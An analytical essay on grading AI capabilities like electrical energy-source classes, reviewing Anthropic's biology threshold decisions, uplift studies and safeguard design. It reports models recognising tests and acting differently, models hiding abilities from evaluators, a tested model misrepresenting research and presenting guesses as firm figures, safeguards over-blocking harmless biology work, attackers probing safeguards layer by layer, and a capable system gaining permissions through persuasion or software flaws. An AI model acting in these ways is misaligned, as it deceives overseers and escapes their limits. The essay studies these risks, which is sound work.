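In the RNA task, the model gets a set of sequences with unexplained scores. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given the same task to 57 people since 2018. A second, higher threshold requires the model to beat the best of them on average. One of the model's eight attempts beat that person at prediction, and Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the American labour market. The virus-shell test uses 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus, so the answers can't have been in the model's training data.

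Small differences in these scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software for the image test, two older models switched order, with Claude Opus 5 falling from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rising from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably doesn't regard such deviations as meaningful differences in ability, but on a different test Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 0.80 threshold by only 0.01. Anthropic also plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

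Biology experts also tested the model, working with it on catastrophic scenarios and rating its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

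In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone experienced in using AI models, and two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the other three, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This exercise comes closest to the wording of CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts, and the results suggest that the model can replace a good part of their knowledge.

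Anthropic decided to treat the model as having crossed CB-1, while acknowledging that nobody can say so with full confidence. It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, although the model had passed the first line on both automated tests for that threshold. Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient. What counted against CB-2 was mostly what the human testers had noticed:

- The model rarely had new ideas and tended to return to the same design.
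- It accepted weak plans and was too optimistic about obstacles until someone challenged it.
- It sometimes misrepresented what earlier research had found.
- It gave guesses as if they were firm figures, and some were wrong by an order of magnitude.

Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". The testers had mostly used an earlier version without refusals, which may have shown these weaknesses more strongly.

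No single score in the system card would have settled the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made the same complaint about the next model, Mythos 5.2, released in November, and asked what higher number would have triggered CB-2. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work of teams that used it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2, though he described the process as gathering data and then going by "vibes". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and commission independent risk assessments.

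The safeguards depend on who is using the model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has classifiers that block risky biology. Vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2. But because the model is so capable in biology, Anthropic set tighter restrictions than it does for weaker models, and these cover some legitimate research that could be misused.

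These restrictions also block harmless work. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched the previous Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August, though work in areas such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits. The model's abilities had stayed the same, and the only change was in how much harmless work Anthropic was willing to block.

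### The schemes beside IEC 62368-1

| | IEC 62368-1 | The three companies' policies | Compute thresholds and the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Volts, milliamperes, watts, degrees and others | Test scores and expert ratings, with no common unit | Training operations; under the code, whatever the developer chooses |
| Source of the threshold | Research on the body, basic standards and experience | Accounts of how a catastrophe could happen | Apparently the size of the largest models; the developer sets the code's tiers |
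| Person or thing protected | Whoever can reach the source, and combustible material | The public | The public |
| Rule from class to safeguard | A set number of safeguards for each class and kind of person | Anthropic: a strong argument that risk is low. OpenAI: safeguards before release if High, during development too if Critical. Google DeepMind: mitigation plans for each critical level | Duties to test, report and publish; the developer picks the safeguards |
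| Treatment of faults | Testers introduce single faults and check what a person can still reach | Mainly attacks by hired testers and bounty hunters, then repairs | Incident reports; the code also calls for tests of the safeguards |
| Who checks | A laboratory, against published limits | The developer, with some outside review | The developer, under a regulator; the code often adds outside evaluators |

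The AI schemes most resemble energy classes in requiring precautions without a record of past disasters. The companies also try to grade the model separately from its safeguards. Anthropic removes the model's refusals for some of its tests, which is comparable to measuring the mains side of a charger instead of its case.

AI testers, like testers of power sources, look for the worst case, by trying to draw out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. In the RNA task, each attempt had two hours, a graphics processor and a limit of a million tokens. When Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and supplied eight graded reports from an older model, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. An engineer can calculate the maximum power of a simple source, but no formula gives the maximum for a model, so testers can't rule out that a better method would raise the score again.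 METR found that seven of the twelve companies' policies covered elicitation. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

Both systems give some people more access than others. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use the less restricted model, much as IEC 62368-1 allows a technician to work on a circuit with the cover off. The match is only partial because the standard relies on technicians to protect themselves from the energy source, while Anthropic relies on vetted users not to harm other people with the model.

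The most obvious feature missing from AI capability grading is a shared scale. Two laboratories can test chargers from different makers and enter the results on the same form. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2, which include predicting the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, inventing methods for computational biology, and running a simulated laboratory. Nobody can compare the scores with Anthropic's to tell which model is more dangerous, though the tests may well be good.

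The companies' policies also have no equivalent of class 2, the grade for energy that causes pain but not injury. OpenAI's High and Critical levels both describe severe harm. None of the three policies defines a milder outcome that people may be exposed to when one safeguard fails, or specifies how many independent safeguards a given ability needs. Anthropic's plans from 2024 described four layers of defence, each meant to catch what the others miss, but those plans were for its own products and didn't set a rule that other developers could apply.

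The thresholds for AI capabilities are also less settled than the limits for energy classes. The 60 V limit for ES1 was already in the old information technology standard. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, revising the threshold for novel weapons once and the one for automated research twice.

An outside measurement has also led to disagreement about that last threshold. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz thinks it had. Anthropic's definition refers to progress in AI's abilities, which doesn't necessarily speed up by the same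 factor as research, and there is no agreed procedure for converting one factor into the other.

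## The argument for grading AI capabilities like energy sources, premise by premise

Nobody seems to have proposed classes like ES1 to ES3 for AI capabilities. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) comes closest. It rates the energy of the system that an AI is part of, from computers and household appliances at the low end to nuclear power and space travel at the top. But this measures the machinery around the AI, so a chatbot on an office computer would rate low however capable it was at chemistry. *PRA for AI Framework*, a catalogue of AI hazards, looks more like the three-block model. It connects "source aspects" of a system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, to the areas of life where harm occurs.

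The argument for such classes therefore has no author, and the best way to build it is from what makes the electrical version work. It needs five premises:

1. Every serious harm from an AI system requires some property of that system, whatever goes wrong, just as every burn requires heat.
2. Testers can measure this property at its worst before release.
3. Data about the people or things at risk show where the class limits belong.
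4. Developers can count safeguards, because two of them rarely fail together.
5. The class stays correct once customers are using the system.

If all five premises held, a committee could write a table of classes and safeguards for AI models. Part of the argument could still hold if a premise failed. For example, if safeguards tended to fail together, developers could still grade a model but couldn't use the grade to determine how many safeguards it needs.

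### A property that every harm needs

A charger whose output can never exceed 20 V is very unlikely to electrocute anyone who touches the connector, however the accident comes about.

The AI counterpart is an inability argument, which usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the model poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of a diamond that is safe from a robber because the robber is an infant, whether or not the vault is locked. Such an argument covers misuse, software errors and badly chosen goals at once. *Safety Cases* rates it as potentially strong enough to stand alone, and cites GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, as a model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

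The difficulty is showing that a model is incapable of causing unacceptable harm. In *Safety Cases*, a red team (people who play the attacker) first lists the strategies that could lead to such harm. It then designs safe "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out those strategies. The first step therefore requires a list of ways things can go wrong, which energy classes let engineers largely avoid. The ES1 limits cover even unforeseen ways of touching a wire, because every shock has to push current through a body, whereas a model's failure on a virology exam rules out only the plans that need virology. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on conventional safety engineering, finds it unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify.

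One reply is to look for a narrower ability that a particular kind of harm requires. To sabotage its developer's work covertly, a model would need stealth and some awareness of its own situation, whatever the project. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case in which one branch argues that the model lacks abilities of this kind. Many of the objections it records would defeat this inability argument if it stood alone. They matter less in the full case because that case relies on control measures, and the paper concludes that there is good reason to drop the inability branch altogether.

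I think the reply preserves much of the premise. Engineers grade a lamp separately for ultraviolet, blue light and infrared, and developers could likewise grade a model separately for covert sabotage and for help with weapons. But they could no longer be sure that a low grade also covers harms nobody has thought of.

*Safety Cases* predicts that inability arguments will eventually stop working as well. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the red team's list. Class 1 would then contain mostly models that few people want to buy.

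Information also differs from energy in that people can use and copy it without depleting it, whereas a battery runs down as it discharges. Once a model has released dangerous instructions, any number of people can copy and follow them, so limiting the model's hourly output achieves little.

### Measuring the worst case in advance

AI testers can look for a model's worst case by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples of people completing the proxy tasks. If the model still fails these tasks, it probably lacks the ability. In 2024, *Safety Cases* described this method as the gold standard for inability arguments, but noted that researchers didn't understand well when it works.

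A charger's class gives an upper limit on what it can deliver, whereas an AI test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's evaluation a lower bound because outsiders with better software around the model, more computing power or different ideas may get more out of it. The gap can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain tasks for AI agents, the method used to elicit a model's capabilities changed the results much more than the version of the model did.

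A power supply also behaves the same on a test bench as in a living room, but a model may behave differently under test than in use. Frontier models can often recognise a test, so Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, built a benchmark that measures how reliably each model does this and how easily models can recognise each test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

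*SayDo* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect on behaviour. It tested models on hazardous tasks ranging from chat to controlling a robot. Where the reasoning was visible, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those in which it kept control of the robot. Most of the episodes with apparent suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of its other episodes.

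Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since some tasks may look both more artificial and more obviously dangerous. In one episode, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, but the model poured the liquid anyway. If suspicion did cause the whole difference, a model that suspected a fifth of its tests would have a measured rate of unsafe behaviour of about 36% instead of 39%, which is a tolerable error. If it suspected every test, the measured rate would fall to 24%, and the error would be too large.

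These figures concern how a model behaves, but a model that hid its abilities would be a worse problem for grading. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that behavioural tests can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates. In its analysis, pushing the model harder doesn't help, though a more discerning evaluator can.

Test scores can also lead to grades that are too high. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer, novices with access to frontier models didn't complete significantly more of a virology workflow in a real laboratory than novices without them. A grade based on the exam would have overstated what those novices could do with the models at the time.

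When a measurement is uncertain, engineers usually leave a margin or declare the higher class. *Safety Cases* recommends a margin too. Testers give the model easier versions of a dangerous task, and if it fails even those, it is presumably far from being able to do the real one. This worked for GPT-2 but works poorly for the strongest current models, which do well on the easier versions and on some of the hard ones. Developers can still declare the top class, and OpenAI did nearly that with Astra's cyber abilities, but if a developer has to declare every new model class 3, the classes no longer distinguish between its new models.

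*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* more modestly suggests that developers publish each result as a lower bound, together with the test conditions. Engineers would find a label such as "at least ES2, with the resistors used in the test" odd, but it would not overstate the result.

### Data about what gets harmed

The limits for electric shock rest partly on experiments in which people received shocks. According to a 1969 article in *Electronics World*, Dalziel and Lee exposed 134 men and 28 women to increasing current to find the point at which each could no longer release a wire. Fish and Geddes (2009), in *Conduction of Electrical Current to and Through the Human Body*, report that most adults can let go when the alternating current is below 6 mA and that more than 99% can't at 22 mA. Dalziel also found in tests on people that a current above 18 mA across the chest stops breathing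 for as long as the shock lasts.

Animal experiments suggest that the current needed to cause ventricular fibrillation is inversely proportional to the square root of the shock's duration, so a shock that lasts four times as long needs only half the current.

Fish and Geddes write that people can let go of direct current up to about 300 mA, twelve times IEC's steady ES2 limit. But the shock data still relate dose to response, so the committee could debate where on the curve to set the limit.

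For AI, the closest thing to a dose-response experiment is an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the laboratory trial already mentioned. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and 77 people could also use three companies' frontier models without the usual safety classifiers. Four of those 77 finished the core tasks, as did five of the other 76.

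That is a difference of one person, so the percentages (5.2% and 6.6%) say little by themselves. The AI group did get further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled estimate put the effect at 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have made novices somewhat worse or more than twice as good. (Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.)

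The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from results like these that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A single threshold for "biology" would have to average over these two kinds of work.

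Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to define precise thresholds in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 non-expert participants or teams, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. They count an improvement as material only if it is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. A pre-release model from Amazon exceeded the thresholds for radiological weapons only. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model stayed below the thresholds in a repeat test.

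This looks much more like IEC 62368-1 than most AI testing does, because the researchers fixed the criteria beforehand and another laboratory could apply them. However, the numbers are less firmly grounded than the standard's. The researchers chose some of the cut-offs in discussion with experts and based others on how often real attacks had succeeded in a list of past incidents. They also acknowledge that the experts' estimates of harm are "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded", since nobody is allowed to carry out the plans.

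The baseline for comparison can also change. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new model with an existing one, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. That is a reasonable way to measure how much danger one more release adds. But if every developer did this, each model could be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and models could eventually become very dangerous without any of them crossing a threshold.

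The biggest gap in the argument is the step from an AI helping one person to someone else being harmed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% on the assumption that a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

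So a fivefold gain in skill corresponds to roughly double the risk. This is the closest anyone has come to a curve relating skill to risk, but I wouldn't use it to set a limit. A quarter of the respondents put the original risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold spread. They had also expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in the real trial, about five times the actual share, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate.

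A defender of the premise can answer that the IEC didn't have curves for everything either and chose some limits by judgement, so a committee could set provisional limits for AI and correct them later. That is reasonable for small harms, which happen often enough to show whether a limit needs correcting, but it is a poor plan for catastrophes, because the correction would come after the event the limit was meant to prevent.

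A better answer may come from the shock limits, which the committee based on when people feel a current and when they can no longer let go, mild effects that come well before fibrillation. AI thresholds could similarly be based on early steps, such as how far novices get through a harmless workflow, because researchers can measure these without hurting anyone. This would work only if progress on the early steps predicted success on the last one. In the laboratory trial it didn't clearly do so, since the AI group was ahead on almost every step but not at the end.

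### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards can be counted under IEC 62368-1 because the standard requires them to be separate. In the 2018 text, for example, equipment that relies on its earth connection as a double safeguard must have two independent earth conductors, so that if one breaks, the other remains.

AI developers also use layers of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, screening its answers with a separate classifier, and checking who its users are. If two layers each let through one dangerous request in 100 and fail independently, one in 10,000 gets past both. A rule like IEC's could then require one layer for class 2 capabilities and two for class 3.

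It is hard to show that layers of safeguards are independent, especially when they are built on the same model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examines a claim that four properties are jointly enough for safety, and notes that this requires the four to have no failure in common. It lists the possibility of a common failure as an open objection of high importance.

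Layered safeguards protect less well against attackers than against random failures. Layered defence is usually described with the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that this model assumes random failure. An attacker can search for the holes. An attacker who has to get through both of the layers above in a single attempt needs about 10,000 attempts, but one who can work on each layer separately and keep whatever succeeds needs only about 200, or 100 per layer.

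The best reply is that some standards already rate products against deliberate attack. UL rates burglary-resistant safes as TL-15 or TL-30 if they withstand testers with tools for 15 or 30 minutes. The testers may study the drawings first, and only the time they spend working on the safe counts. The IEC 62443 series, on the security of industrial control systems, has four levels defined by the attacker. Level 1 is for casual or accidental violations, and level 4 is for determined attackers with sophisticated methods and extensive resources.

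Standards can therefore cope with bad intent if they rate how much effort it takes to get through the barriers instead of counting them. An AI safeguard could be rated "forty hours against a skilled team", for example, which would be more useful than a count of layers. Developers already hire people to produce such figures.

A safe has two advantages over an AI safeguard, though. A thirty-minute delay is useful because an alarm can bring the police in that time, and a burglar who has learned to open one safe still has to travel to the next. A method for getting past an AI safeguard can spread online in an afternoon, which makes the rating out of date for every copy. Delay helps most when someone is watching and can stop the misuse, and least when a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

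*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that AI research neglects the option of designing out the hazard. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data might be an example. Like limiting an output to 20 V, this would aim to remove the hazard itself. Attackers can't extract material the model never saw, though a capable model may be able to work some of it out.

### The class after the sale

A charger normally keeps the class it had when it left the factory. A given version of an AI model seems similar in one respect, because it consists of fixed numbers that don't wear out.

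But customers usually connect a model to other systems, such as search engines, databases, laboratory software and other models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how this changes what a model can do. GPT-4 could explain step by step how to use protein design tools, while newer agents can increasingly run some of the design work themselves. Experts can also use them to try many more designs than before. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists as an open problem the possibility that added tools and memory might give a deployed model an ability to act covertly that testers never saw.

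For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that testers assess the configured system, including its tools and permissions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* goes further. One of its core assumptions is that design choices about the model alone can't make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. By the same reasoning, every charger would have to be graded together with the house it is used in.

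IEC faces a small version of this problem. Equipment such as a telephone switch may connect to dozens of lines, and the device at the far end of each line can leak a little current into it. Normally this current flows harmlessly to earth, but if the earth connection comes off, all of it can flow through anyone who touches the case. IEC tells engineers to add up the currents, assuming 0.25 mA from each line unless they know the real figure is lower.

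Each of those currents is half the ES1 limit of 0.5 mA. Twenty lines together carry 5 mA, which is exactly the ES2 limit at mains frequency, and 24 lines carry 6 mA, so connections that are each harmless can add up to class 3. If the switch is earthed, the manufacturer must then provide for a second, permanent earth connection and add a warning.

The rule is easy to apply because the engineer needs to know only how many other devices there can be. It would carry over directly to anything about AI agents that adds up, such as money spent or messages sent. A committee could set a default amount per agent and multiply it by the number of agents. Skill doesn't add up this way. A thousand copies of a weak agent may all make the same mistake, or they may divide a task and finish something that none of them could do alone, and no one has a formula that predicts which will happen.

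IEC's instructions for testing linked equipment may be more useful here. The laboratory tests devices separately if they have separate mains connections, and as one piece of equipment if they share a connection. Agents that share an account or a set of passwords could likewise be graded as one system, however many programs are running.

The other reply is to let the class change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats safeguards that no longer match a model's real capabilities or autonomy as a hazard in their own right. It would require the system to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. A music player already does this on a small scale when it moves from RS1 to RS2 and warns the listener. A company that runs a model on its own servers could do it too, at least for changes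 it can detect, but nobody can do it for a model that people have already downloaded.

### Grading what a system can deliver

Much of the trouble so far comes from trying to measure what a model can do. The power source classes avoid a similar problem by grading what a circuit can deliver at its terminals. The argument is strongest if AI systems are likewise graded by their permissions, such as how much they can spend, which networks they can reach, which accounts they hold and what machines they can operate.

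Several premises are stronger if AI systems are graded by their access to money and networks instead of their capabilities. Spending limits can be measured in currency, and network access can be specified as a list of addresses. A spending limit enforced by a bank is an upper bound, unlike a test score, and it holds whether or not the model cooperates. Amounts of money can also be added across agents, and businesses know a good deal about how losing a given sum would affect them.

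Williams and Yampolskiy's second rating comes close to this. They wrote that the harm from the AI systems of 2021 "is limited to power that we put directly in their control". To estimate the maximum damage, they imagine a human adversary taking over the AI's controls and doing as much harm as possible. I like this method because it covers accidents, attacks and bad goals without anyone having to decide which is likely.

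Their own example shows that estimates of the maximum damage depend on which safeguards people trust. Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. Someone who trusts the backup cooling would put the maximum damage at a lost day of production. Someone who doesn't would put it at the loss of the core, and someone who also doubts the containment building would put it at harm to millions of people. IEC 62368-1 settles such disputes by grading the source before counting the safeguards. If AI developers did the same, nearly any agent with unrestricted internet access would be in the top class. That may be right, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which of those agents needs the most attention.

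Limits on an agent's permissions also have to be enforced. When testers classify a power supply, they introduce faults inside it to see whether the output rises. The equivalent for an agent is to ask what it could do if its spending limit failed. A limit that the bank enforces is much closer to a fuse than one that exists only as an instruction to the model, because the instruction is part of the system being tested.

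The deepest objection is that an intelligent system might not stay within the permissions it starts with. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an AI hazard as a threat that comes mainly from a program's "cognitive sophistication" and not from the actuators "to which the system initially has access". A 15 W supply cannot obtain another 85 W, but a capable system might obtain further permissions by persuading someone to grant them or by finding a flaw in the software that withholds them. Its permissions limit it only as long as it lacks the ability to extend them, so testers would still have to measure its ability.

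### A chatbot without tools

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that can only return text. It can't browse the web, run programs or remember earlier conversations. Its permissions put it in class 1, the same class as a pocket calculator.

It can still hurt people through what they do with the text. A parent might follow its wrong advice on the dose of a medicine, or someone who wants to make a weapon might get competent help. The permission grade doesn't account for either risk, much as the shock limits don't cover the danger of a coin cell lodged in a child's throat.

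Counting the reader as an output and grading a chatbot by what a reader can do would give every chatbot the same grade, from GPT-2 to the strongest model on sale, because they all have the same readers. Telling chatbots apart requires grading the advice they give.

A chatbot's ability doesn't give a single scale for its harms. As models improve, they should give fewer wrong doses to parents asking about medicine, but they also become more useful to someone seeking help with weapons. Energy classes need a quantity that never becomes safer as it increases, so these two harms would need separate grades. The weapons grade could rest on uplift studies, despite their gaps. Error rates would be a better measure than ability for the dose grade, and researchers could collect them fairly easily.

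The safeguards would differ as well. A warning to ask a pharmacist may help the parent, but not someone who is looking for the danger. IEC's allowance for trained people also wouldn't work for that user, because more training makes the chatbot's help more useful to them.

### A modest agent that can pay

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to order office supplies. The agent has ordinary abilities and would fail every test for dangerous knowledge, so a scheme based on ability would put it in class 1. But it has a payment card. The bank limits the card to $200 a day and to a list of suppliers, and the owner reads the statement once a week.

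The most that the firm can lose in payments before the owner notices is

L = n × r × t

where *n* is the number of agents, *r* the daily limit and *t* the number of days between checks. For one agent this gives 1 × $200 × 7, or $1,400. It makes no difference whether the agent misreads an invoice, believes a forged email or obeys someone who has broken into it. This is what energy classes do well, and here an AI system gets the same benefit without any list of failures.

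The owner can also change the class the way an engineer changes a current limiter. A daily check cuts the maximum to $200, and a limit of $50 with a weekly check gives $350. If $1,400 would be painful for the firm and $20,000 would ruin it, the owner even has a natural meaning for classes 1, 2 and 3. (A larger firm would draw the lines elsewhere.)

If 10,000 firms use the agent with the same settings and one forged invoice fools every copy, the total loss in a week could reach $14 million, though each firm would see only its own $1,400. IEC's rule for touch currents suggests that the company selling the agent should add up the losses, since it knows how many firms use it.

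A limit on spending is also a less reliable limit on harm than a limit on power is. With an unrestricted card, the agent could spend $200 on computing time, a stranger's labour or goods that the firm should not own, and the harm might then have little to do with the price. The list of suppliers therefore matters at least as much as the spending limit, and a card without such a list should get a higher class at the same $200. The formula also omits the consequences of the agent ordering the wrong part for a machine that someone's safety depends on.

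The chatbot needs an ability grade, and the agent needs a permission grade. Electrical engineers already grade the same circuit separately for shock and fire, but those two grades don't affect each other. For example, a supply doesn't gain watts because its voltage is high. In systems with both great ability and wide permissions, the ability may change what the permissions allow, and a scheme that grades the two separately will be least reliable for those systems.
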